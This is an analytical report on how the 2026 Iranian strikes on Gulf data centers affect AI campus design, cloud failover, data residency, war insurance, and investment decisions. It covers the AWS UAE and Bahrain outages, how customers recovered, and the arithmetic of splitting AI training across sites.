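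A link of 10 terabits per second between two sites carries 1,250 gigabytes per second. A 500-megawatt site might have 250,000 chips, so each chip's share would be 5 megabytes per second. That is too little for the two sites to work as one big computer.

Developers get around this with data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes as training several copies of a model at once. Each site trains a complete copy on different data, and the sites then combine their changes. The heaviest traffic stays inside each site. A full copy of one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each comes to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, so sending it over the 10-terabit link takes

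16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 seconds.

A signal takes 0.0015 seconds to travel through 300 kilometers of fiber, so within a country the size of the UAE, the capacity of the link matters far more than its length.

The table assumes that two sites compute for 20 seconds per step and that their chips wait during each exchange.

| Link speed | Time per exchange | Time lost, exchange every step | Time lost, exchange every 100 steps |
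|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 7% | 0.1% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 44% | 1% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 89% | 7% |

Training across ten sites loses more time than training across two. If the ten sites pass partial sums around a ring, each sends about 1.8 copies' worth of data, which takes 2.9 seconds at 10 terabits per second and raises the time lost from 7 to 13 percent. Exchanging data less often avoids most of that loss, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. Developers can also send data while the chips are computing, so the losses in the table are closer to a worst case.

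### Results from several data centers

AI companies were working on splitting clusters across sites before the war because it is hard to find enough electricity for a huge cluster in one place. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data center, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though the distances between the data centers are not public.

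In 2025 NVIDIA reported training a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of single-site speed. No two places in the UAE are that far apart. But 3,072 chips need only a few megawatts, so the test does not show that two 500-megawatt sites would do as well.

Much slower connections can work if the sites exchange data rarely. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter example, on computers on three continents. The chips were busy about 83 percent of the time. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which each site trains locally and coordinates with the others over long-distance networks.

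Compression can shrink the exchange. *GeoMesh* (2026) uses sign compression, which sends only whether each number should go up or down. This takes 1 bit per parameter instead of 16, so the 1.6-second exchange would take 0.1 seconds, but it discards information about how large each change should be.

Another approach, pipeline parallelism, puts different layers of the model at different sites, and each site passes its intermediate results to the next. *GeoPipe* (2025) tested a version on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers. It reports that slow shared links can badly degrade performance and describes dedicated high-capacity networks as impractical. *CrossPipe* (2025) aims to schedule the work so that chips can keep computing while data travels between sites.

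Pipelines are a poor choice under attack, because losing one site removes part of the model and stops the rest. In the raid of 20 drones on ten sites, a training run that needed all ten would have a 64 percent chance of stopping, no better than on a single campus. With data parallelism, the surviving sites each have a complete copy of the model and can continue from the last saved version, if the software allows it. *Agora* points out that conventional large-scale training assumes hardware fails only occasionally, which is a bad assumption in a war.

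Distance is not a serious obstacle to splitting the campus in the UAE, but connecting the sites would take a lot of fiber along several routes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that American hyperscalers could use the large amount of unused fiber already laid in the United States. Emirati developers would need a similar surplus or new cables, and an attacker could also cut that fiber.

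Operators could also keep each training run at one site, so that it doesn't depend on links between sites. Epoch AI expects the first gigawatt to match the computing power of about 2 million NVIDIA H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. A 500-megawatt site would therefore match about a million, which is enough for all but the largest training runs.

### Humain and other Gulf projects

Daniel Benaim, a former US State Department official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that every country in the region would look for ways to reduce the risk. There is little public sign that others have changed their layouts.

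After the March strikes, Tareq Amin, chief executive of Saudi Arabia's Humain, said the company's strategy was "built on geographic diversity and multiple fiber-optic routes" (Oladimeji, 2026, *Humain Acquires 211 Plots in Saudi Arabia for Data Center Development*). Wang reports in *Iran conflict threatens Gulf data center boom as attacks mount* that Humain was relying on this strategy to reduce the risk of disruption.

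The strategy probably predates the war, since the company is unlikely to have acquired 211 plots in the 11 days between the first strike and Oladimeji's article. The company had started building in both Riyadh and Dammam by August 2025, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025).

Plans for Humain's project on the Red Sea coast also predate the 2026 strikes. In September 2026 the company and the developer DataVolt announced that they had started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, part of the Neom development. The site is much farther from Iran than Riyadh is, but MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) traces the project to a February 2025 agreement and attributes the site's appeal to land, energy and undersea cables. In October the Dutch cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement to use up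 to 50 megawatts there, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

Qatar's announced projects are too small to need splitting. Fortune's *Gulf AI boom is driving the race to control the data highways* (2026) reports that the developer Meeza finished a 4-megawatt expansion in July and that another company, Syntys, is aiming for 120 megawatts by 2030.

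Unlike the reported Emirati redesign, Humain's biggest plan keeps all its capacity on one site. MEED Projects' *Humain* (May 2026) describes a 6-gigawatt campus on 24 square kilometers in the Riyadh area, divided into six 1-gigawatt plots. In October Humain invited bids for 100 megawatts there, with an option to double it, at an estimated cost of $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). If Humain builds the whole campus, Saudi Arabia will have more computing capacity in one place, and on less land, than the UAE planned before the war.

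## Keeping data and services in other zones and countries

Spreading computers over several sites protects a bank's records only if more than one site holds a copy. Cloud companies have long offered this through availability zones. When the first UAE zone lost power on March 1, applications that ran across all three zones kept working, according to AWS. The next morning a second zone failed, and AWS began sending customers to other regions. Most of its Gulf customers have since moved their work abroad, which makes copies in other countries the most widely adopted protection since the strikes.

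### How a service survives the loss of a building

A payment service can run on servers in three zones. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, sends every server a short test message every few seconds. If the servers in one zone stop answering, the load balancer automatically sends customers' requests to the other two zones, usually within a minute.

The records are harder to protect than the servers because every copy has to stay current. Many databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change once two copies have recorded it. If one zone burns down, the other two still form a majority and can keep accepting changes.

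If two of the three zones fail, the copy of the data in the third may be intact, but it stops accepting changes because it can't reach a majority of the copies. The software there can't distinguish zones that have burned from zones that have only lost their network connection. If the other two were still taking payments and the third accepted changes too, the same account could end up with two different balances.

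To save space, file storage software often cuts each file into pieces and calculates some spare ones instead of keeping full copies. For example, it might cut a file into six pieces, add three spares, and store three of the nine in each of three zones. Any six are enough to rebuild the file. This takes 1.5 times the space of the original, while three full copies would take three times. The file can still be read if one zone is lost, but if two are lost, it can't be read until one of them comes back.

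Failover also needs idle machines. If three equal zones each keep a third of their machines idle, any two have just enough capacity to take over the work of the other. To survive the loss of two zones, each would have to keep two thirds of its machines idle, which few customers would pay for.

### The second failure

Amazon's main file storage service, S3, is designed to withstand the total loss of one zone, and AWS reported that it ran normally after zone 2 lost power. Customers who had to switch zones by hand had more trouble, because they were competing with other customers for new servers in the two remaining zones. By nine that evening AWS was warning of longer waits and advising customers to try other types of server.

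Many customers also had internet addresses attached to servers in the failed zone and could not move them to replacement servers. AWS fixed this about 13 hours after its first notice, four hours before Zone 3 failed.

Saving and retrieving files then became unreliable across the region. Nobody could start a new server, although those already running in zone 1 were supposed to keep going. The website and command-line tools for controlling systems also failed, just when customers needed them to get their data out. AWS had partly restored the website by early March 3, Gulf time. It had already advised customers to recover from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe."

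AWS's Bahrain region took a month to fail. One zone went down on March 2, and that night AWS suggested that customers consider backing up their data outside the region if they could, according to Pingoru's copy of its notices. On March 26, the database company MongoDB warned in its outage log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that customers could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain. By April 1 those databases had stopped working, and MongoDB could not move them or restore their backups. Its customers therefore had a little over three weeks, from March 2 to March 26, to move out of the region.

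### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose that each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and that the failures are independent. The chance that two or more fail in the same year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about once in 3,400 years. Now add a 0.5 percent yearly chance of an attack that hits several zones. The total rises to about 0.53 percent, or once in 190 years, which is about 18 times the original risk. Nearly all of it comes from the attack, so making each zone more reliable would hardly help.

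A second region greatly reduces the risk, but only if the same war is unlikely to reach it. In the table, a region counts as lost when two or more of its zones fail. The third row is for a case in which half of all attacks on one region also hit the other.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing everything | On average |
|---|---|---|
| One region, independent failures only | 0.03% | Once in 3,400 years |
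| One region, with attacks | 0.53% | Once in 190 years |
| Two regions exposed to the same war | 0.25% | Once in 400 years |
| Two regions with unrelated risks | 0.003% | Once in 36,000 years |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody can measure the yearly chance of an attack. For a country that Iran has already attacked and threatened again, 0.5 percent is probably too low. At 5 percent, a single region would fail about once every 20 years.

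The calculation also counts two failures in the same year even if they happen months apart. Ordinary faults rarely overlap because engineers usually fix the first within hours or days. War damage takes much longer to repair, so an attacker doesn't need to hit every zone at once. Bahrain's first zone was still down when the second failed in April.

### The notices of September 15

AWS posted a notice for each country on September 15. In the UAE, it could not restore resources and data "hosted exclusively" in zone 2, which probably means virtual disks and databases that customers kept only in that zone. AWS was still trying to recover such systems in the other two zones, along with services that spread their data across the region. Backups made inside the UAE region may be among the data it was still trying to recover, so some customers with backups could still be waiting for them.

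The Bahrain loss was larger. AWS could not restore anything that existed only in that region, according to its full notice, reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* AWS wrote that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand." It said it had assessed all the affected equipment and "exhausted every option" for data that customers had not moved out in time.

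AWS reported that most UAE customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. In Bahrain, most customers had left the region before the second zone failed. Amazon had said earlier, in a statement on Bahrain, that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world.

AWS helped the remaining Bahrain customers restart elsewhere, using backups where they had them and "alternative solutions" where they did not. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, applies that phrase to most customers in both countries, but in the notice it refers only to those still in Bahrain when the region failed. These customers are the most likely to have lost data permanently. AWS did not explain what the alternative solutions were.

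AWS has not published how much data it lost or how many customers this affected, as CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes. It had posted nothing further by mid-November, according to Sentivel's copy of its notices. "Most customers" could mean 60 percent or 99 percent. The phrase also refers to customers who are operating again, and they could still be missing some records.

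### How long customers took to recover

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, the UAE's third-largest lender by assets, announced on March 4 that its mobile app and contact center had been down for about 48 hours (ADCB, 2026). Branches, cash machines, cards and web banking kept working, so customers could still access their money.

ADCB blamed "regional IT disruptions," according to EnterpriseAM's *Dubai’s data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem*, and has not named Amazon as the cause. The National's *Banks can't afford to fall behind on AI* (2026) described the link between that week's bank outages and the strikes as unclear. The timing suggests a link, since the second UAE zone failed on March 2, 48 hours before the announcement. If so, the bank's app may have survived losing one zone but not two.

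An ordinary fault can do as much harm as an attack. In July, a problem unrelated to any attack caused intermittent trouble with ADCB's app for about a week. The National reported that the bank now plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on its digital services over two to three years. The bank has not announced how much of this will pay for copies of its data and services elsewhere.

Careem, a Dubai ride and delivery company, was fully operational by Tuesday, March 3, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. That was within two days of the first strike. EnterpriseAM also listed the delivery company Talabat and the trading app Sarwa among the recovered services, and said such services recovered by moving to Amazon sites in Europe, the United States and Asia.

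EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, was also a customer, and its website was down for more than a day. The staff restored the site from a backup in another country, then added the missing data by hand from their office computers. A publisher can do this because its staff have drafts of their articles, but a payment company that lost an afternoon of transactions would have to reconstruct them from other banks' records.

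The most detailed log comes from Kong, a software company whose Konnect service manages the connections between other companies' programs. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records its first errors on March 1 and new ones the next morning, when the second UAE zone failed. The company decided to move to the two working zones in Bahrain, which it expected to take a few hours. Two hours later, important Amazon services in Bahrain were not responding either. Kong had almost everything running there within 24 hours of the second failure.

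Kong chose Bahrain as its new location on March 2, but on April 2 it announced an indefinite outage there and asked customers to move to its sites in Europe, Australia, India or the United States. AWS had already reported damage in Bahrain when Kong chose it, and the same country was attacking both Bahrain and Kong's previous location. Kong probably chose Bahrain because it was nearby and customers could stay in the Gulf.

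### Backup, standby and active copies

Engineers judge a copy by how long the service takes to return and how much recent data is lost. The targets for these are called the recovery time objective and the recovery point objective. The figures below are typical rather than exact, and the costs exclude what is already spent on running the service at home.

| Copy in another country | What runs there | Time to recover | Recent data lost | Extra cost |
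|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup only | Nothing, only stored data | Hours to days | Hours, up to a day | 5–15% |
| Standby | An up-to-date database and a few servers | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes | 20–50% |
| Fully active | Everything, serving customers all the time | Seconds to minutes | None to a few seconds | 100% or more |

Suppose a bank handles 100 payments a second, makes a backup at 2:00 every morning, and loses its data center at 4:30 in the afternoon, the time of the first UAE strike. It would lose 14.5 hours of records, covering about 5.2 million payments. With a standby database running five seconds behind, it would lose the records of 500 payments.

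With only a backup, the bank also has to rent servers, install its software and load the data before it can reopen. With a standby, it has to add servers and switch over, and somebody may have to order the switch. Snowflake, which stores and analyzes business data, told customers who already had a second copy to start the switch themselves, according to its status log, *AWS* (2026). One reason to leave this decision to a person is that a false alarm could otherwise move all of a bank's services to another continent.

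Fully active copies need no such decision. MongoDB told customers whose databases spanned several regions that they might notice little or nothing. But both sites accept changes at the same time, so if someone withdraws the same $500 in two countries at once, each site may approve it before receiving a record of the other withdrawal. Developers can avoid this by having one site handle all changes to a given account, or by making both sites confirm every withdrawal, which is slow over long distances.

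A live copy does not replace a backup. If an employee or a hacker deletes a bank's customer list, it disappears from the second site within seconds. A careful bank therefore also keeps older backups, even if it runs in two countries.

For a service that costs $100,000 a month, a backup abroad might add $10,000, a standby $30,000 and a fully active copy $100,000. Companies can mix them; a delivery company, for example, might keep its orders on a standby and its old receipts in a backup.

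### Distance, spare machines and rehearsals

A cable route from the UAE to Germany is perhaps 7,000 kilometers long, so a signal takes about 70 milliseconds to make the round trip, compared with about one millisecond between two zones. If a bank waited for a data center in Germany to confirm every payment, each payment would take about 70 milliseconds longer, and payments that affect the same account would have to queue. Most companies instead confirm the payment locally and send the copy afterward, so the standby runs a few seconds behind.

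The delay also means that an application and its database have to move together. An application in Dubai that makes 30 requests in a row to a database in Germany would need more than two seconds to show one page.

Spare machines may run short when thousands of customers move on the same day. Within hours of the first strike, the UAE's remaining zones were short of some types of machine. Europe has far more capacity, but Justin Copie, who runs the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. He was speaking mainly of AI, where a customer who has not reserved chips may find none. A customer whose standby has its own reserved servers doesn't have to compete for machines, which is part of what the customer pays for.

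Another obstacle is that cloud companies copy some data between zones automatically but leave customers to arrange their own remote backups, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A small company that paid for storage in three zones could easily have thought its data was safe.

Recovery plans can also have small faults that nobody notices until the plans are used. On March 5, two days after moving to Bahrain, Kong discovered that one group of its internet addresses still pointed to the failed UAE region. Some customers had been getting errors the whole time. A rehearsal would probably have exposed the mistake.

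Encryption keys are a more serious example, because a backup in Germany is useless if the key that unlocks it exists only in the UAE. AWS lists its key-management and sign-in services among those disrupted there, so a company should practice its recovery with the home region completely switched off. This takes staff time and risks an outage on a normal working day, and many companies put it off.

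### Residency rules and the central bank's exception

A data residency rule requires certain data to stay inside a country. Regulators want to inspect a bank's records without asking a foreign government, and to keep foreign courts from demanding those records. The UAE Central Bank requires financial institutions to keep customer and transaction data in the country. The institutions must also have a backup, ideally at a separate site in the UAE, according to The National (2026).

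The rule lets a bank store its second copy with another provider or on its own servers in a different emirate, and in March that copy would probably have survived. But both copies would still depend on the same air defenses and power grid. Amazon customers who had to keep data in Bahrain had only one Amazon region to use. No customer appears to have publicly blamed a residency rule for losing data.

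By March 10, nine days after the first strike, the UAE's central bank had sent banks short-term "no-objection certificates" that let them move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which credits The Banker. Unlock Blockchain, citing unnamed banking executives, reported that recovery sites outside the country were being approved case by case, with no permanent change of policy.

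Abdul Aziz Al Ghurair, the chairman of the UAE Banks Federation, confirmed the exception in May and told reporters that the strikes on the data centers had "triggered" it, The National reported. The exception is temporary and monitored weekly, and it lets banks send data out and bring it back. In August The National still described the residency rule as in force.

Even with permission, moving was not easy. Al Ghurair said that a bank needs storage, a contract with another company, and a place with its own servers, and that arranging these overnight costs more. A bank that starts looking after an attack may have to pay whatever the seller asks. He also said banks were allowed to "explore" hosting abroad, which suggests that many had not finished in May, but he did not say how many had moved anything.

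If permission to keep data abroad is only temporary, a bank may not want to invest in a standby there. The standby would take months to build and years to pay for itself, and the regulator could order the data home next quarter. A permanent rule could let banks keep an encrypted copy abroad, for instance with the keys in the UAE and a spare set in an embassy. The foreign host could not read the data, and the bank could still recover it if the keys in the UAE were lost. No Gulf regulator is known to have proposed this.

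As of March 10, Semafor had found no similar loosening elsewhere in the Gulf. The Bahrain region failed three weeks later, and other regulators may have acted since that report or in private.

### Ukraine's transfer and Estonia's data embassy

Ukraine's government had kept its data on servers in its own buildings. On February 17, 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament changed the rules so that the data could be moved to commercial clouds. Microsoft later wrote that Russia targeted a Ukrainian government data center in an early cruise missile attack. If that is right, Amazon's data centers were not the first to be attacked from the air, though they may have been the first commercial ones.

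Ukraine moved part of its data out by road. Amazon sent in suitcase-sized storage devices, which Ukrainian officials filled and sent back out through Poland. Each device holds about 80 terabytes, so the more than 10 petabytes that Ukraine had moved by mid-2022 would fill about 125 of them. Sending that much data over an uninterrupted 100-gigabit-per-second line would take more than nine days.

Banks followed under a wartime exception from Ukraine's central bank, similar to the one in the UAE. PrivatBank, the country's largest, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of data in less than 45 days, according to Amazon. Even at that speed, a bank in Bahrain that had started on March 2 would have finished in mid-April, about two weeks after the region failed.

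Ukraine's example fits the Gulf well in one respect, because the copies went to countries that the attacker was unwilling to bomb. It fits less well for AI campuses, because Ukraine was moving registers and bank records, which are small compared with the computing in a campus. A government cannot send a gigawatt of chips to Germany the way it can send its land register.

Ukraine relied on contracts with private companies. Estonia, which had worried about a Russian attack for years, wanted stronger legal protection, so in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to set up the first data embassy. Estonia keeps its own servers in a Luxembourg government data center, with copies of its population, land, business and other registers. Luxembourg's police and courts may not enter the space or seize the data without Estonia's consent, much as they may not enter an embassy.

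A data embassy would answer the Gulf regulators' main objection to foreign storage, since the data would stay under the home country's law. But it requires a treaty, which can take years to negotiate, and it normally covers state records rather than the data of banks and delivery companies. Its protection against missiles comes from storing the data far away, not from legal immunity.

Gulf governments have mostly worked on the opposite arrangement, in which foreigners store data in the Gulf. A 2018 Bahraini law lets data that foreign customers store in Bahrain remain under their own country's law, and a draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would let foreign governments open data embassies there. In January 2026, a few weeks before the war, the UAE and India agreed to explore digital embassies with each other. An Emirati digital embassy in India would be about 2,000 kilometers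 from Abu Dhabi, close enough to keep a standby copy that is a fraction of a second behind.

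## Costs, insurance and the decision to build in the Gulf

A bank can keep a copy of its records in India for a modest sum, but a second gigawatt campus costs about as much as the first. A company considering a campus of that size in the Gulf has to decide how much protection to buy and who will cover the loss if that protection fails, or else build somewhere else.

### Who pays for what

The owner of a data center pays to rebuild it after an attack. The chips inside may belong to a tenant, and in an AI data center they can cost more than the building. At the JLL price, a 1-gigawatt site costs about $12 billion without chips, so chips and other equipment presumably account for most of Stargate UAE's $30 billion. A cloud company loses the fees it would have charged, and its customers lose business and any data they had not copied elsewhere.

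The people who pay for protection are not always the ones who benefit. A developer has little reason to build a stronger roof over a tenant's chips unless the tenant pays more rent for it. Governments pay for Patriot batteries, which protect a data center's neighbors as well as the data center.

### War exclusions

Insurers can cover fires cheaply because fires in different buildings are mostly unrelated. A war can damage hundreds of buildings in a week, so most property policies exclude war damage, and owners have to buy that cover separately (*Conflict and geopolitical instability*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons). If an Iranian drone sets a data center on fire, an ordinary property policy will probably not pay, even though it covers other fires.

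Owners can buy terrorism insurance or broader political violence insurance, which can also cover riots, coups and war. A policy limited to terrorism may not pay if the attacker is a state's armed forces. In March S&P Global reported that damage from the Iranian attacks would lead to claims under political violence and "war-on-land" policies. The rating agency Moody's expected one of the first large claims to come from Bapco's refineries in Bahrain.

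A data center can also lose income without being hit, for example if Iran destroys the power station that supplies it. Contingent business interruption insurance covers losses caused by damage to a supplier. In *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods expects disputes over which suppliers count. If operators shut down servers to keep them from overheating, the firm advises them to argue that the loss of function is itself physical damage. A delivery company whose app stopped because Amazon's building burned could face the same dispute over suppliers with its own insurer, which could also invoke a war exclusion.

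### Prices and limits after the strikes

By March 10, insurers and brokers had received hundreds of requests for political violence and terrorism cover from data centers, ports, hotels and other businesses in the Gulf, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers see surge of political violence cover requests* (2026).

Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon told Hoffman (2026, *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*) that the annual price of a policy paying up to $100 million for war and terrorism damage had risen from $250,000 to $5 million, or 5 percent of the maximum payout. S&P Global Ratings gave a higher range for real estate, 6 to 8 percent of the property's value, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026). The table applies both rates to a 20-megawatt data center that cost $240 million to build.

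| Basis for the price | Yearly premium before the war | Yearly premium in early April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aon's example (0.25%, then 5%) | $600,000 | $12 million |
| S&P's range (well below 1%, then 6–8%) | Well below $2.4 million | $14.4–19.2 million |

At 5 percent, the owner would pay the price of the building in premiums every 20 years. These prices date from the week before the ceasefire, so they may have fallen since. However, Iran's attacks in July gave insurers a reason to keep them high.

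The amount of cover available also shrank. Peiser said a developer could buy up to $3 billion for a single property before the war, but less by April. Leader's Edge (2026), an insurance industry magazine, put the cost of an average-sized data center at $500 million to $2 billion. Before the war, an owner could therefore insure an ordinary data center in full, but only a tenth of Stargate UAE. Reinsurers have also raised prices and reduced the amount they will cover, according to Insurance Business' *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market*.

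Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility "that can be taken out by a $5,000 drone," as Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* reported. His price for the drone is too low, since a Shahed costs at least $20,000 by the usual estimates, and one drone would damage only part of a site that large. But his doubt about insurance was justified, because $20 billion was far above the limit on coverage even before the war.

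Splitting Stargate UAE into ten $3 billion sites would bring each one within the old limit, but insurers still might not cover all ten because they also cap the total they could lose in one country.

### Amazon's $150 million

Many reports say that the strikes cost Amazon $150 million in customer credits and that its insurance did not cover the loss. Amazon has confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson told CSO (2026), a security trade publication, that AWS was waiving all usage charges in its UAE region for March, but gave no dollar figure.

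Forbes took the $150 million estimate from the technology news site The Register, and neither Forbes nor later reports say who calculated it. The estimate covers only March, and Amazon was still suspending some billing on April 30, according to *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026), so its total waived charges are probably higher. But multiplying $150 million by the number of months since then would overstate the loss, because many customers moved to other Amazon regions and paid for service there.

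The claim that Amazon's insurance did not cover the damage rests on a general remark about the industry. Tom Harper of the insurance broker Gallagher told Forbes that "typically a policy excludes war," but he did not mention Amazon's own policies. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* turned this into a statement that insurance had not covered the damage. DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) went further, saying that Amazon's insurance "won't pay a dollar of it."

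Amazon has not said whether it had separate war cover in the Gulf. If it did, its insurer might refuse to pay for charges that Amazon chose to waive, but would still owe money for the damaged buildings. The claim that Amazon had no cover is therefore plausible but unproven.

Amazon could afford the loss either way. The estimated credits equal 0.6 percent of the $23.9 billion in operating income that Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports for the first quarter. The filing also mentions "self-insurance liabilities," which means the company covers some of its own risks, but it does not state that these include war. Replacing the three damaged data centers at $2 billion each, the top of the range for an average-sized one, would cost less than 3 percent of the $220 billion that, according to Haranas, Amazon planned to spend in 2026. A developer with a single Gulf campus could not absorb its loss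 so easily.

### Governments as insurers

A government can take on the risk that private insurers refuse. Israel, for example, compensates property owners for war damage from a state fund. A Gulf government could promise to pay for losses above the $3 billion that the market once covered. No Gulf government appears to have announced such a guarantee for data centers.

State ownership is the closest substitute for a government guarantee. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, writes that the Gulf states provide the capital in many of these projects, which greatly reduces the risk to American hyperscalers. A state that owns a campus bears the loss if Iran destroys it, even if it has signed no guarantee. However, it would have to pay for rebuilding while it also needed money for interceptors and power plant repairs, and possibly while the war was cutting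 its oil exports.

A guarantee could also weaken protection, because an owner who expects full compensation has less reason to build separate generator yards. The government could avoid this by requiring such measures as a condition of the guarantee, or by having the owner pay the first part of any loss.

### When $3 billion of protection pays

Suppose the owner of a $30 billion site is considering $3 billion of extra protection that would last ten years. If the protection lowers the yearly chance of losing the whole site by Δp, it saves an average of Δp × $30 billion a year. It pays for itself if

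10 × Δp × 30 ≥ 3, so Δp ≥ 0.01.

The protection must therefore cut the yearly risk by at least 1 percentage point, for example from 1.5 percent to 0.5 percent, and so save an average of at least $300 million a year. Savings in later years are worth less than money spent today, and discounting them at 8 percent a year raises the threshold to about 1.5 points.

The result also depends on how much an attack destroys and how long service is down. The table assumes the site earns $10 billion a year, and it ignores discounting.

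| What the protection would prevent | Cost of one such attack | Required cut in the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, property only | $30 billion | 1 point |
| Total loss and two years without service | $50 billion | 0.6 points |
| A tenth of the site destroyed, property only | $3 billion | 10 points |
| A tenth destroyed, and that tenth out of service for nine months | $3.75 billion | 8 points |
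| A tenth destroyed, and the whole site out of service for nine months | $10.5 billion | 2.9 points |

The last two rows have the same physical damage, but the attack in the last row costs nearly three times as much because it stops the whole site. Protection that keeps the undamaged nine tenths running would save $6.75 billion per attack, even if it prevented none of the damage. Such measures, including separate power supplies and fire compartments, cost far less than $3 billion. If protection cost $300 million, all the thresholds in the table would fall to a tenth of their current values.

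Insurance prices give a rough idea of whether protection could cut the chance of losing the site by this much. Before the war, cover cost 0.25 percent a year. If the chance of loss was no higher than that, no protection could have lowered it by a full percentage point. In April, cover cost 5 percent, and if the risk was close to that, protection could lower it by much more than a point.

If the protection removes four fifths of the risk, it saves 4 points in a year as dangerous as April's price implies and 0.2 points in a year like those before the war. Reaching the 10 points needed over a decade would take a little over two dangerous years. The number of dangerous years required is probably higher, because the premium also has to cover partial damage and the insurer's costs and profit. Spending $3 billion is too much for an owner who expects a lasting peace. But two or three dangerous years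 in ten are easy to imagine, since Iran threatened data centers again as recently as November.

### Companies that paused, waited or went ahead

Pure Data Centre Group, a British developer, reportedly paused investment in the region after the strikes, but some people in the industry told Forbes they had seen no cancellations. Forbes also cited JLL figures showing about 1 gigawatt of data centers running in the Middle East, 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 gigawatts planned. Companies can still cheaply withdraw from most of the planned capacity, so a lack of cancellations in the spring was weak evidence of commitment.

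OpenAI is the most important undecided tenant. It had agreed to be the first tenant of the UAE-US AI Campus and eventually to take 1 gigawatt, or 20 percent of the campus's capacity. In mid-September it still had not signed a lease, according to unnamed people quoted in the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper.

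OpenAI was willing to sign large leases at the time, having leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company a month earlier, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The lease doesn't show that the war caused the delay in Abu Dhabi, since the two sides may have disagreed about price or terms. The reported redesign would be another reason to wait.

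OpenAI remains involved in Abu Dhabi. By early November it had signed agreements there on energy, investment and government uses of AI, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for the company. These agreements and talks do not commit OpenAI to a building within range of Iran, and as of early December there was no public confirmation that it had signed the lease.

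| Company | Position since March | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Replacing damaged equipment, with no reopening date | Announced |
| G42 | First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE due by the end of 2026 | Under construction |
| OpenAI | No signed lease for Stargate UAE in September | Unnamed sources |
| Oracle | Partner in Stargate UAE, no withdrawal announced | No comment to Reuters in September |
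| Microsoft | Still planning data centers in Saudi Arabia | Announced |
| Humain | Building 100 megawatts at Oxagon and inviting bids for 100 near Riyadh | Under construction; out to tender |
| Nebius | Up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon | Preliminary agreement |
| Brookfield and Qatar's sovereign fund | $20 billion data center partnership going ahead | Confirmed by Brookfield, according to Soliman |
| Pure Data Centre Group | Investment paused | Reported |

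### Whether to build within Iran's reach

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who had warned about drones in 2025, argues against concentrating critical computing within Iran's reach. The argument is stronger for data centers than for refineries, because oil must be extracted where it lies, while the owner of an AI cluster can avoid the risk by building elsewhere with enough power and fiber. Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg, told Axios that the "huge bet on the Gulf" looked in hindsight like "not really a great decision."

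Enough power is hard to find elsewhere. Dominguez told Axios that before the war, people expected to build with allies in the Middle East if the United States could not build enough at home. Moving a project to a country with a ten-year wait for a grid connection would avoid Iranian drones but delay the computing.

Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that it still makes sense to build in the Gulf after the war because the region has state investors who can wait decades for a return, cheap energy, and a location close to users in South Asia and East Africa. He also argues that threats can strengthen a country's commitment to an industry, and cites Taiwan, which built its chip factories under the threat of a Chinese invasion.

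The point about capital has held up best, since Humain and G42 kept building after March with state money. The comparison with Taiwan is weaker because China had not bombed Taiwan's factories, and because those factories depend on skills that are hard to find elsewhere, while a customer can rent the same AI chips in many countries.

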